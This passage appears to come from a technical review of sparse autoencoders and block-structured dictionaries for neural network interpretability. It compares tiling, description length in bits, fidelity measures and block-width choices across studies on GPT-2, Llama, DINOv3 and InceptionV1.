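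They then studied layer 19 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using five types of SAE with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. For features such as temperature, age, years and weekdays, restricted R² kept rising as they allowed more latents, and levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the span dimension. They conclude that these SAEs are in the dilution regime. On the years curve, some latents respond to the last digit and peak every ten years, while others respond to the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives a simpler example from the temperature curve, where a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end and a latent for extreme heat is active at the other.

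The capture test is strict for SAEs whose latents take only non-negative values. Two such latents can cover at most half of a circle centred on the origin, so an SAE that covers the circle with only four latents, one for each direction along two axes, would still fail the test. The plateau rules out this solution only if it lies well above twice the span dimension. The tuning curves are better evidence of overlapping tiles, because they show latents active on limited stretches of the curve.

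### When tiles take latents from rarer features

Tiling can also affect which features an SAE learns. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath treat training as a division of N latents among features. If feature i is present on a share p_i of inputs, and L_i(n_i) is the loss on it with n_i latents, training minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)\qquad\text{with}\qquad\sum_i n_i=N$$

A feature with one fixed value needs only one latent, so a wider SAE uses its extra latents for rarer features. But a curved feature can keep taking up more latents if each one covers another part of the curve and lowers the feature's loss a little.

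Suppose the loss on a feature falls as n^(−β) when n latents are assigned to it, and the i-th most common feature has a frequency p_i proportional to i^(−(1+α)). The best allocation gives each feature latents in proportion to p_i^(1/(1+β)). If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N, the total number of latents. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds five times as many features. In one simulation, a single curved feature took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million of them found only 3 million features.

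Whether tiling keeps lowering the loss depends on how much the radius varies. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained SAEs on points from hollow spheres. For spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with β roughly 0.05. When the radius varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about 2d latents for a d-dimensional feature, which probably means two latents per axis, one for each sign.

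The encoder is a likely reason for the difference. Dalili and Mahdavi's proof that an ℓ1 penalty favours extra directions applies at any radius that is large enough relative to the penalty, but it assumes the best possible code for every input. A ReLU encoder activates a latent when the input's dot product with the latent's direction exceeds a threshold. A point of radius 2 that is 60 degrees away from that direction has the same dot product as a point of radius 1 along it, so one threshold can't confine the latent to a narrow range of directions at every radius.

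TopK selects latents by comparing their activations, so if the encoder has no offsets, it selects the same latents at every radius. The experiments with varying radius used ReLU and JumpReLU, a variant with a learned threshold, so their reassuring result may not hold for TopK. In Llama, Bhalla and colleagues found that TopK latents divided the space around the weekday circle by angle, while the latents of ℓ1-trained SAEs divided it along straight boundaries.

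Michaud, Gorton and McGrath leave open whether real SAEs lose many features in this way. They looked for decoder columns with nearly identical neighbours in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and found few. In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one they examined, those neighbours were never active. Adjacent tiles in the circle example have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so they would have found tiling this fine. They would have missed coarser tiling, such as seven directions spaced evenly around a circle, where neighbours have a similarity of only 0.62. An InceptionV1 SAE had many more close neighbours, though some may be duplicates.

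Their estimate of α seems to contain a mistake. They plot the frequencies of Gemma Scope latents against rank, measure slopes between −0.57 and −0.74, and infer that α is between 0.5 and 0.7. But their formula gives a slope of −(1+α), so α would be negative, which is the harmless case. The corrected estimate doesn't settle the question either, because latent frequencies may differ from feature frequencies.

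Curvature can also leave an error that extra width does little to remove. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) analysed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from 68 layers and found that the geometry of a layer's activations helps to predict how quickly error falls with width. In tests on 150 synthetic shapes, intrinsic dimension determined how quickly error fell, and curvature determined how much remained at the largest width. The Gemma result suggests that matching a structured dictionary's error could take a much wider flat dictionary in some layers than in others. It doesn't identify which features are curved, because the measurements covered the whole cloud of activations in each layer.

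### Price a tiled group as one curved latent

The 613-bit code for three active tiles per circle is long because it encodes every tile separately. Zemel and Hinton (1993), in *Developing Population Codes by Minimizing Description Length*, devised a shorter code for such cases. In their autoencoder, every hidden unit has a position in a low-dimensional "implicit space" in addition to its usual weights. Training encourages the active units to form a bump in this space. The sender transmits only the centre of the bump, μ, and the receiver predicts the activity of each unit from its position x_j:

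$$\hat b_j=\frac{e^{-(x_j-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{-(x_i-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

The width σ is fixed. Training minimises

$$E=\sum_j\frac{(b_j-\hat b_j)^2}{2V_B}+\sum_k\frac{(a_k-c_k)^2}{2V_R}$$

where b_j is the actual activity of unit j, a_k and c_k are the inputs and outputs, and V_B and V_R are fixed variances. The first sum is the bump-error, the cost of correcting activities that don't fit the bump. The second is the reconstruction error.

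In one experiment, Zemel and Hinton trained 100 hidden units on small images of a shape at random positions. Each unit came to respond to one neighbourhood of positions, and together the units covered all of them. The method also worked when the shape's orientation varied and each unit had a third implicit coordinate.

The same method can measure the description length of a tiled group in an SAE. In the example with three active tiles per circle, specifying the 16 active groups takes 148 bits and sending 16 centres takes 80, for a total of 228 bits, the same as for curved latents. The sender also has to transmit the bump-error and each group's strength. Zemel and Hinton didn't need to send the strength because their activities always add up to 1. The dictionary doesn't shrink, because the receiver still needs all 32 columns for each circle.

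The bump-error shows whether a group behaves like one curved latent. Llama's last-digit latents would fit badly, because a latent that peaks every ten years has no single position on the timeline.

The groups also have to be found first, and similarity between decoder columns is an unreliable way to find them. Bhalla and colleagues compared several measures on three latents each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings and rates of joint activity separated the three groups clearly, but cosine similarity did not. The test was small and used latents already known to belong to each feature.

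Zemel and Hinton had to fix the number of implicit coordinates in advance. They proposed calculating each coordinate's description length based on the ratio of its variance to the required accuracy, which is close to the rate-distortion formula for block coordinates. A coordinate with the same value for every input would then add nothing to the total description length.

### The curve block in InceptionV1

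The 16-dimensional InceptionV1 block for curved lines shows how much the choice of code can matter. Fel and colleagues split the loop that it traces, as a synthetic line turns through a full circle, into harmonics. The first three, one for each of the loop's main planes, contain 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance:

$$m(\theta)\approx\sum_{\omega=1}^{3}\big(u_\omega\cos\omega\theta+v_\omega\sin\omega\theta\big)$$

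The vectors u_ω and v_ω span the plane of each harmonic. To check that the higher harmonics come from the network, Fel and colleagues kept only the first harmonic of the block's input and replaced the rest with noise of equal energy. The second and third harmonics then each had about 0.04% of the variance.

We can count the bits needed to encode the loop as we did for the circle, scaling its total variance to 1 and treating each harmonic as a perfect circle. If we keep the first three harmonics and allow a further error of 0.1, the angle needs 49 steps, or 5.6 bits. Encoding the six coordinates on a grid takes about 21 bits, because the grid encodes each coordinate separately even though the angle determines all six. The second and third harmonics make the loop longer, so the same error limit requires smaller steps in the angle. With the first harmonic alone, 25 steps would be enough.

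So for the images in this sweep, describing the block's contribution takes one angle. Natural images also vary in contrast and in how sharply a line bends, so the block's contributions may lie off the loop. To find the block's description length on natural images, one should measure how far its contributions lie from the nearest point on any scaled copy of the loop. If the distances are small, each contribution can be described by an angle, a strength and a small correction, like the bump-error. Otherwise, it takes several coordinates.

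### What a curved decoder adds to the dictionary

The receiver can reconstruct a point on a curve from its angle only if it already has the curve. A loop with three harmonics in a 768-dimensional space lies in a six-dimensional subspace, which has 4,572 free parameters. The loop's shape within that subspace adds at most 36 numbers, or about 360 bits at the precision for one million activations. The estimator of Fel and colleagues counts only the parameters of the flat subspace, so a curved latent needs an extra term for its shape.

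*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that recover concepts from activations, includes a method that uses a different kind of curve. It averages the activations for each value of a concept, projects the averages onto a few principal components, and fits a cubic spline (a smooth curve) through them. For 12 months in three dimensions, the dictionary would store 36 coordinates for the averages, plus the subspace and its offset. If a small neural network generates the curve instead, all the network's weights count toward the description length.

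Simple curves like these add little to the dictionary's description length. But if that length leaves out the curve's shape, a decoder could use a curve that passes through every activation in the dataset. For a million activations, 20 bits would specify the position of any one of them on the curve and so identify it exactly, but the decoder would have to store 768 numbers for each activation. Counting latents and coordinates would not reveal the problem, because the dictionary contains a single latent with one coordinate. Testing on held-out activations would, since most of them would lie far from the curve.

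A curve that sweeps back and forth across a whole subspace would pass the held-out test, and its shape can be simple to describe. Such a curve has to pass through all 225 cells of the square around the unit circle. Specifying a position along it therefore takes 7.8 bits, as many as the two coordinates it replaces, although the active-coordinate count falls from 2 to 1.

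## Match two dictionaries before comparing them

Any two dictionaries differ in several counts at once, so a comparison has to hold some of them equal. The choice of what to hold equal can change the result a great deal. On GPT-2, SASA uses a sixth as many active latents as a flat SAE when both codes contain the same number of coordinates, but two-thirds as many when both have about the same effect on the model's predictions.

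| Held equal | What this fixes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents | Latents to look up for one activation | The structured code carries more numbers |
| Active coordinates | Numbers in the code | The flat code can combine columns more freely, but needs more bits to list them |
| Decoder columns | Parameters to store | The structured dictionary has fewer latents to switch on |
| Training tokens | Data and most of the computing time | One design may learn faster than the other |
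| Reconstruction | Accuracy by one measure | Equal errors can destroy different information |
| Bits | Length of the description | The result depends on the code, the precision and the permitted error |

Some of these quantities can be matched at the same time. Dalili and Mahdavi match columns, coordinates and training tokens in one experiment, but their dictionaries still differ in active latents, reconstruction and bits. It is safer to train each kind of dictionary at several levels of sparsity and compare the resulting curves at equal reconstruction quality.

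It makes sense to train both dictionaries on the same number of tokens because producing the activations takes most of the time. On Mistral-7B, producing them took about 25 times as long as SASA's own training passes on the same tokens. Equal data doesn't guarantee that both dictionaries have finished learning, so it helps to repeat a run with a different number of tokens. On a measure of how well the model still predicts text, a GPT-2 SASA dictionary with 12,288 columns and an L0 of 60 scored 97.1% after 150 million tokens and 97.3% after 300 million, so more data would probably not have changed its ranking.

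Beating an older flat dictionary is weak evidence for blocks, because scores can differ more between two flat dictionaries than between SASA and a flat one. Dalili and Mahdavi compare SASA with published ReLU SAEs, without matching width or tokens. On Mistral-7B, SASA scores 95.1% against 94.1%, with half the columns, half the tokens and an L0 of 80 instead of 285. On GPT-2, where both dictionaries have an L0 of 60, SASA scores 97.1% against 98.0%. A TopK SAE from the matched experiments scores 99.2% at the same L0 as the published GPT-2 SAE, with half as many columns. That 1.2-point improvement is larger than either gap between SASA and a ReLU SAE.

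Dictionaries that closely match in sparsity and explained variance can still differ in other properties. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares several flat designs at an L0 of 32. Four of them explain 92% or 93% of the variance, but their scores on one measure of dictionary consistency range from 0.51 to 0.80.

### Set the fidelity by what the activations are for

Fel and colleagues tested how accurate a reconstruction has to be by deliberately degrading DINOv3's activations. They trained linear probes (linear models that predict an answer from the activations) to classify images, label the parts of a scene, and estimate depth. They then rounded every entry of the activations to a multiple of a step size, trying 13 step sizes, and ran the same probes on the rounded activations without retraining them.

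Classification and scene labelling hardly got worse until R², the share of variance preserved, fell to about 0.8. Depth estimation needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. Because of these thresholds, the main description-length results for DINOv3 allow an error of 20%, but the results at 10% are more suitable for depth estimation.

The floors come from rounding, however, which changes most entries a little, while a dictionary can lose one feature completely and reproduce the others well. If depth estimation relies on a feature that accounts for 1% of the variance, a dictionary without that feature can still reach an R² of 0.99 and be useless for the task. The floor is a reasonable starting point, but one should then run the same frozen probes on each dictionary's reconstructions.

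For a language model, the obvious task is predicting the next token. The usual test replaces a layer's activations with their reconstructions and measures the model's cross-entropy loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct token a lower probability. *Aligned Training* (2026) defines the recovered cross-entropy as

$$\frac{H^*-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0}$$

where H_orig is the loss with the original activations, H* the loss with the reconstructions, and H₀ the loss when every activation is zero. Zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that most scores end up close to 100%, and small differences between them can matter. If the loss were 3 normally and 10 after zeroing, a score of 99.6% would mean an increase of 0.028 and a score of 98.7% an increase of 0.091.

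Among ordinary SAEs, explained variance predicts this loss fairly well. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the error of SAEs for Gemma 2 9B into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder. Each part contributed to the increase in loss roughly in proportion to its size.

The two measures can disagree when dictionaries have different training objectives. End-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the model's output, and *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) notes that they generally have a high squared error but change the output distribution little. Similar explained variance can also go with different cross-entropy scores in different models. The SASA dictionaries in the comparison with published SAEs explain 98.8% of the variance in GPT-2 and 98.6% in Mistral-7B, but their cross-entropy scores are 97.1% and 95.1%,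 so a floor from one model should not be applied to another.

### Equal error can destroy different information

Even within one model, reconstructions with the same error may suit different purposes. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves this for linear readouts, which predict a quantity from the activations by ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights).

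Two reconstructions of the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) each change one of them. Reconstruction A changes the first to (1.5, 0), and reconstruction B changes the second to (0, 1.5). Both have a squared error of 0.25 and an L0 of 1. If we fit a readout with a moderate penalty to a quantity that is 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second, it predicts 0.5 for the first activation from the original data, 0.69 from A and 0.5 from B. B preserves this readout exactly, but A is better for the opposite quantity.

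Deshpande then trained SAEs to preserve readouts. An extra loss term penalises differences between the predictions of two ridge regressions for random targets, one fitted to the original activations and the other to the reconstructions. In three paired runs on GPT-2 Small, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 31, these differences fell by 10.6% to 11.4%. Reconstruction error was lower than the ordinary SAE's in every run, but by at most 0.4%, so the dictionaries would have looked equal in a comparison based on error and L0.

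The other results were mixed. The new SAEs did clearly better on 67% to 69% of random targets, and the ordinary ones did clearly better on 9% to 10%. When GPT-2 ran on the SAEs' reconstructions, its predictions on ordinary text changed slightly less with the new SAEs. But on prompts where GPT-2 has to work out which of two people receives something, its accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the new SAEs than with the ordinary ones. On another model, Pythia-160M, probes limited to five latents detected concepts slightly less well with the new SAEs.

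These dictionaries are all flat, and changing the loss was enough to make their errors differ. Block and flat dictionaries differ far more, so they are even less likely to lose the same information. A comparison should name the tasks that matter, test them directly, and also report one overall measure of error.

### SASA's matched comparison on GPT-2

In their main comparison, Dalili and Mahdavi give every dictionary 24,576 columns and 120 active coordinates, and train each on 300 million tokens of web text with the same optimizer, learning rate and decay schedule. The flat baselines are TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs (the last learn nested dictionaries of increasing width).

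SASA has a cross-entropy score of 98.7%, against 99.6% for TopK and Matryoshka and 99.7% for BatchTopK. SASA therefore falls 1.3 points short of a perfect score, about three times TopK's shortfall of 0.4 points. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge this drawback and weigh it against SASA's lower absorption and better prediction of which weekday or month a token names.

SASA and the flat baselines are not fully matched. SASA receives layer-normalized inputs, so each activation has its mean removed and its scale standardized. The baselines receive raw activations, so errors on tokens with large norms count for more. SASA's learning rate also rises gradually over a 1,000-step warm-up, which the baselines don't have.

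The warm-up covers about 1.4% of training, so it is unlikely to explain much. Normalization could help SASA by making inputs more uniform, or hurt it by putting less weight on tokens that matter for the loss. Training a TopK SAE on normalized inputs would settle the question. A shared learning rate can also suit one design better than another, so each design should ideally have its own.

SASA's nuclear-norm penalty may also account for part of the gap. In a synthetic test by Dalili and Mahdavi, adding the penalty lowered explained variance from 98.3% to 97.2%. The penalty's coefficient was much larger in that test than in the GPT-2 runs, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to those runs.

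### The GPT-2 sweep in bits

With the same number of coordinates, SASA needs fewer bits but TopK reconstructs better, so neither is better on both measures. A fair comparison needs several sparsity levels. Dalili and Mahdavi report scores at several levels for dictionaries with 12,288 columns, and the bit counts below are this report's estimates based on those scores.

For TopK, the description consists of the set of active columns and 7 bits for each non-negative value. SASA has 2,048 groups of six columns. Its description consists of the set of active groups and 8 bits for each coordinate, including the sign:

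$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{TopK:}\quad & \log_2\binom{12{,}288}{L_0}+7L_0\\
\text{SASA:}\quad & \log_2\binom{2{,}048}{L_0/6}+8L_0
\end{aligned}
$$

| Active coordinates | TopK, bits | TopK, score | SASA, active groups | SASA, bits | SASA, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 510 | 98.7% | 5 | 288 | 95.8% |
| 60 | 963 | 99.2% | 10 | 568 | 97.3% |
| 120 | 1,809 | 99.5% | 20 | 1,119 | 98.5% |
| 240 | 3,380 | 99.8% | 40 | 2,200 | 99.3% |

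In every row, SASA has a shorter description and a lower score than TopK, the flat dictionary. But TopK does better when entries from different rows are compared at similar description lengths or scores. TopK with 30 active latents takes 510 bits and scores 98.7%, while SASA with 60 active coordinates takes 568 bits and scores 97.3%. SASA needs 20 groups and 1,119 bits to get close to 98.7%. To score about 99.2%, TopK takes 963 bits and SASA takes 2,200.

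SASA still uses fewer active latents than TopK, with 20 against 30 at the lower score and 40 against 60 at the higher one. But each active SASA group takes about 56 bits to describe, compared with 17 for an active TopK latent.

The 7 and 8 bits are assumptions, so the next table varies them. The first number in each heading is for TopK values and the second for SASA coordinates.

| Dictionary | Score | 3 and 4 bits | 5 and 6 bits | 7 and 8 bits |
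|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 30 coordinates | 98.7% | 390 | 450 | 510 |
| SASA, 60 coordinates | 97.3% | 328 | 448 | 568 |
| SASA, 120 coordinates | 98.5% | 639 | 879 | 1,119 |

The first two descriptions have the same length at about 5 bits per TopK value. With coarser rounding, SASA's description is shorter, but its score is still 1.4 points lower. When the scores are nearly equal, TopK has the shorter description at every precision in the table. The scores come from unrounded codes, and very coarse rounding would lower them by an unknown amount.

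The estimate may overstate the bits SASA needs because it gives all six coordinates the same precision. If a group's contributions vary mostly in two directions, the other four coordinates need few bits. For 20 groups to match TopK's 510 bits, each group's coordinates would have to fit into an average of 17.6 bits instead of 48. That is possible if groups use only about two of their dimensions, which a histogram of the trained codes could test. TopK's values could also have a shorter code, so a comparison would have to adjust both estimates in the same way.

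The most important omission is the residual. Similar cross-entropy scores don't imply similar squared errors, and SASA may explain more variance with its 120 coordinates than TopK does with 30. If so, a full description would need more bits to correct TopK's reconstruction than SASA's. If the residual is normally distributed with equal variance in all 768 directions, reducing that variance by a factor of r takes 384 log₂ r bits. The gap between 510 and 1,119 bits would close at r = 3, where TopK leaves three times as much variance unexplained as SASA, and the published scores don't rule this out.

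Other factors affect the comparison less. The two dictionaries store almost the same number of parameters, and unequal activation rates would shorten both descriptions. SASA's layer normalization would add about 16 bits per token if the receiver needs the original mean and scale.

### Why DINOv3 points the other way

Fel and colleagues found that block codes give shorter descriptions than flat codes on DINOv3 at every width and sparsity they tested, but on GPT-2 the flat code appears to be shorter. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results.

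The comparisons put different limits on the flat baselines. In the DINOv3 study, no dictionary has more than 64 active latents, and those with blocks of eight or more columns have at most 32. A flat dictionary therefore has at most 64 active coordinates, while the block dictionaries have up to 384. When the number of latents and the number of active latents are held fixed, the block dictionary also has more columns. The flat code then leaves a larger residual, and its description length includes the bits needed to correct it. On GPT-2, the flat SAEs could use as many coordinates as SASA.

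The DINOv3 grid already contains fairer pairs. For example, a block dictionary with 8,192 latents of width four, 16 of them active, has as many columns and active coordinates as a flat dictionary with 32,768 latents, 64 of them active. Comparing their description lengths would require no new training. An even better comparison would use the shortest flat description found at any sparsity, after extending the flat runs beyond 64 active latents.

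The studies also measure fidelity differently. The DINOv3 count sets a permitted squared error and includes the residual, using a smooth formula that tends to favour wider blocks. The GPT-2 estimate leaves out the residual and compares cross-entropy scores. Blocks might capture variance efficiently but lose small components that the model's predictions depend on.

The level of accuracy is a less likely explanation. A coarse tolerance favours blocks because each coordinate takes fewer bits, but Fel and colleagues report the same advantage for blocks at an R² of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. On GPT-2, using fewer bits per coordinate did not reverse the ranking at equal scores either.

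Block width is not the main reason SASA takes more bits than TopK on GPT-2. The best DINOv3 blocks are narrower than SASA's groups of six, but Dalili and Mahdavi also trained SASA with groups of four. With 120 active coordinates, that version scores 98.8% and takes about 1,200 bits by the same estimate, more than twice the 510 bits TopK takes to score 98.7%.

Finally, blocks may suit images better than text. Properties such as lighting vary continuously across an image, while many features of text may need only one number. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity is the wrong assumption for language. To separate this explanation from the others, someone would have to run the same dictionaries on both models, with the same baselines and the same count of bits.

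### A test with known answers

A reconstruction score cannot show whether a dictionary has found the network's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs with 3,200 latents on synthetic data with 20 active features on average, and sets their L0 to 20 to match. Three of the four SAE designs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features.

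Fel and colleagues therefore tested their block dictionaries on synthetic activations too. They used the same types of shape as Bhalla and colleagues and also summed points from four shapes at a time. They used 128 shapes, half of them line segments, in a 128-dimensional space and added no noise.

The score measures how well one unit of the dictionary recovers one shape:

1. Find the block whose activity best predicts when the shape is present.
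2. Set all other blocks to zero and decode.
3. Calculate how much of the variance in the shape's true contribution the result explains.

An ideal decoder that knows which subspaces are active reaches 0.99. The table gives the average over shapes for each method, including two other structured dictionaries that Fel and colleagues modified.

| Method | As designed | After the change |
|---|---|---|
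| Block-sparse featurizers | 0.93 to 0.97 | |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

SMixAE, an autoencoder that Francel proposed in 2026, has many small "experts", each with a few coordinates, and selects among them across a whole batch of inputs. Its encoder uses a rectifier, which treats positive and negative values differently. Fel and colleagues removed the rectifier and selected the strongest experts separately for each input.

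MFA stands for mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model that *From Directions to Regions* (2026) applies to language models. MFA divides activation space into regions, each with its own centre and a few directions of variation. It treats every activation as coming from one region. When several regions could have produced the activation, MFA averages them with weights that add up to 1.

MFA reconstructs an activation as a weighted average of points, which works badly when the activation is a sum. If one shape contributes (3, 0) and another contributes (0, 2), the activation is (3, 2). Averaging those two points with equal weights gives (1.5, 1), and no other weights that add up to 1 give (3, 2). Fel and colleagues kept the subspaces that MFA had learned but changed the decoding. They selected the few subspaces that best fit an activation, then combined points from them to minimize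 the error.

This change raised the score from 0.38 to 0.88, so the original score was low mostly because of how MFA combines its subspaces, not which subspaces it learned. Fel and colleagues describe the new decoding as a heuristic because it drops the assumption that each activation belongs to one region. The benchmark also assumes that activations are sums, as block dictionaries do. It shows which methods work if that assumption is true, but not whether it is true of a real network.

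### Does scoring one unit per shape favour blocks?

A score for single units would be unfair if it allowed a flat dictionary only one column per shape. Fel and colleagues avoid this by allowing the SAE one column for each dimension the shape spans, such as two for a circle and three for a sphere. Their SAE also has signed values, so two columns along the axes are enough to reproduce a whole circle.

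The score still penalises tiling heavily. Suppose a flat dictionary covers a circle with 32 directions and uses one at a time. All 32 together explain more than 99% of the variance, but any two reproduce only the points in their own tiles, so the score is about 0.06.

A low score can therefore mean that the SAE has spread a shape over many latents or that it has failed to represent the shape at all. This distinction seems to matter a lot. In Dalili and Mahdavi's synthetic test, which kept all latents in place, the explained variance of TopK and SASA differed by at most about three points with 64 active coordinates. The single-unit scores of flat and block dictionaries differ by about 40, although the two tests use different data.

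The single-unit score is the right one when the aim is to find a unit that someone can study on its own, and the advantage blocks have on it is fair. A comparison of how much information the dictionaries preserve should instead score all latents together. A good benchmark would report both scores, along with a curve showing how the flat dictionary's score rises as it is allowed more columns. If a benchmark improves the other dictionaries, it should also improve the flat ones. Fel and colleagues improved SMixAE and MFA but left the SAE unchanged, although grouping an SAE's latents after training nearly doubled its recovery in Jerpelea and Ananthram's test.

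The average over shapes also hides how well the SAE recovers each kind of shape. Half of the shapes are line segments, for which a single column is ideal. If the SAE recovered all of these perfectly, its overall average of 0.53 would mean it averaged only 0.06 on the curved shapes, about what clean tiling of a circle would produce. If it averaged 0.53 on both halves, it would have failed even where its assumptions hold. Separate scores for each span dimension would distinguish these cases.

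## Choose how many dimensions each latent gets

If a block latent has fewer columns than its feature has dimensions, the rest of the feature ends up in other latents or in the error. If it has more, the extra columns go unused or represent something else. Anyone training a block dictionary therefore needs a criterion for choosing the width b.

### Reconstruction follows the budget

Reconstruction error can't be that criterion. On DINOv3, Fel and colleagues found that reconstruction improved whenever they increased the number of latents, the number of active latents or the block width. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* reports the same effect of width in MolmoAct2, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. This is expected, at least for the Vanilla variant, where a block with four columns can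 copy any block with three by leaving one column unused. The best achievable error therefore never rises with width.

The ranking reverses when the number of active coordinates is fixed. Narrower groups then reconstruct better, because an encoder can combine them in more ways. On GPT-2 with 30 active coordinates, the SASA dictionaries of Dalili and Mahdavi have a cross-entropy score of 95.8% with groups of six and 96.8% with groups of two, while the flat TopK SAE scores 98.7%.

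Wider blocks also score better on some interpretability tests. Fel and colleagues looked for the single latent that best detects each ImageNet class, and the advantage of blocks over an SAE grew with b. But they fitted a direction inside the block for each class, and a wider block offers more directions to choose from.

### The DINOv3 sweep in bits

Wider blocks leave a smaller residual but have more coordinates to transmit, so the total description length can be lowest at an intermediate width. Once every residual variance is below the permitted error δ, the exact rate formula implies that further columns only add bits.

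Fel and colleagues trained their three variants with combinations of nine block widths from 1 to 32, four dictionary sizes from 4,096 to 32,768 latents, and four sparsity levels from 8 to 64 active latents. They excluded combinations with more than about 160,000 columns or 400 active coordinates, which left 96 configurations per variant and 288 in all. The table gives results at the 20% error floor, which they based on DINOv3's performance on image tasks.

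| Variant | Width with the shortest description | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Grassmannian | 2 to 4 | Clearest minimum, near 3 |
| Vanilla | 1 to 3 | Closer to a flat dictionary |
| Group Lasso | Tolerates the largest blocks | Fewest bits for the support, more for the residual |

The best width tends to fall as the dictionary gets more latents, but the limited grid makes this trend hard to judge. With 32,768 latents, the widest blocks tested had four columns, so wider blocks could not have come out best. Only four configurations per variant had blocks of 16 columns, and only one had blocks of 32.

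Fel and colleagues also warn that the minima are shallow and the grid is coarse. They consider the direction of the effect reliable, but not any single value of b. It would therefore be a mistake to choose three columns over four based on these curves.

### When the best width is 1

Where the Vanilla variant had its shortest description at b = 1, the flat SAE did at least as well as every block size tested, so blocks don't always give shorter descriptions for this variant. Fel and colleagues say in their summary that all three variants describe activations more compactly than flat dictionaries, but they claim this for every dictionary size and sparsity only for the Grassmannian variant.

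The baselines differ too, because each variant's flat baseline is the same design with b = 1. The Grassmannian baseline is an SAE whose encoder is a scaled copy of its decoder, whereas the Vanilla baseline learns its encoder freely, as ordinary SAEs do. So the clearest win for blocks is over the more restricted SAE. Comparing the best Grassmannian blocks with the Vanilla baseline would be fairer and would need no new training.

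However, the estimator penalises wide Vanilla blocks because their columns are shorter. With 64 active latents at high precision, the penalty is at least 64 bits at b = 2, 152 at b = 3 and 256 at b = 4. Fel and colleagues instead attribute the lower optimum to the fact that the Vanilla dictionary can spread structure across columns. Using the variances of the contributions would separate the two explanations.

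### How many dimensions a latent uses

A latent doesn't have to use all its columns. To measure how many it uses, one can collect its coordinates on the inputs where it is active and compute their covariance matrix. Suppose a latent with three columns has

$$
C=\begin{pmatrix}5&3&0\\3&5&0\\0&0&2\end{pmatrix}
$$

The axes inside a block are arbitrary, so we need the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix to see how the variance is distributed. These are 8, 2 and 2, so one direction holds two-thirds of the variance. The variances of the individual coordinates don't show this, because the first two are both 5 and those coordinates are correlated.

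Several measures convert the eigenvalues λ_j into a number of dimensions. All give 1 when all the variance is in one direction, and the first three in the table give b when the variance is spread equally over all b directions. Here p_j is the share of the variance in direction j.

| Measure | Formula | Example matrix | InceptionV1 loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | Σλ_j / λ_max | 1.5 | 3.4 |
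| Participation ratio | (Σλ_j)² / Σλ_j² | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ p_j ln p_j) | 2.4 | About 6.7 |
| Directions that hold 90% of the variance | Count from the largest | 3 | 7 |

The last column applies the measures to the loop that the 16-column InceptionV1 block traces as a curved line rotates. These values assume that each harmonic is a perfect circle. None of the measures equals 1, the loop's intrinsic dimension.

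Utilization is the effective rank divided by b, or 0.79 for the example matrix. Dalili and Mahdavi use "effective rank" differently, for a 90% count like the one in the last row, and they apply it to the weights D_gE_g instead of the coordinates. Stable rank is also ambiguous. Fel and colleagues define it as the squared Frobenius norm over the squared spectral norm, but describe it in one place as a property of the code and in another as a property of the code's covariance. The table's formula corresponds to the code. Applying their definition to the covariance matrix would give 1.1 for the example.

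On DINOv3, the mean stable rank levels off between two and four, even for blocks with 16 columns. Fel and colleagues conclude that DINOv3 features are roughly three-dimensional on average. But at 16 columns, the Vanilla and Grassmannian variants have a utilization of about 0.6 to 0.66, or an effective rank of about 10. Group Lasso has a utilization of about 0.17, or an effective rank of 2.7.

The same Vanilla and Grassmannian blocks have a stable rank of about three and an effective rank of about ten. These figures are compatible. For example, if one direction holds a third of the variance and the other 15 share the rest equally, the stable rank is 3 and the effective rank is 11.5. "Roughly three-dimensional" therefore describes how dominant the largest direction is, but many smaller directions may still matter.

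Some of the smaller directions are probably interference. The Grassmannian encoder projects the whole activation onto a block's subspace, so other active features can add variance along directions that the block's own feature doesn't use. One can test this by removing a block's smallest directions and checking whether the reconstruction gets worse.

A simpler rule is to give each latent as many dimensions as it has eigenvalues above the permitted error δ, because directions with eigenvalues below δ take no bits at the exact rate. In the example, this gives three dimensions if δ = 1 and one if δ = 3. The count is valid only if the coordinates are in the same units as the activations.

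Low utilization also explains why Group Lasso can use wide blocks. If a 16-column block uses only about three dimensions, its other coordinates take few bits to encode, so the best block width can be much larger than the dimension of the features.

### What the average hides

To choose a width, one needs the whole distribution of dimensions across latents. A mean of three could come from a dictionary in which 80% of latents use two dimensions and 20% use seven. Giving every latent three columns would then leave one column unused in each latent of the first group and lose four of the seven dimensions in each latent of the second. The InceptionV1 loop has a stable rank of 3.4, but its three largest directions hold only 68% of its variance.

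Average stable rank also differs between networks, so the range of two to four does not apply to all of them. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* reports a mean of about 5.3 for blocks with 16 columns in MolmoAct2.

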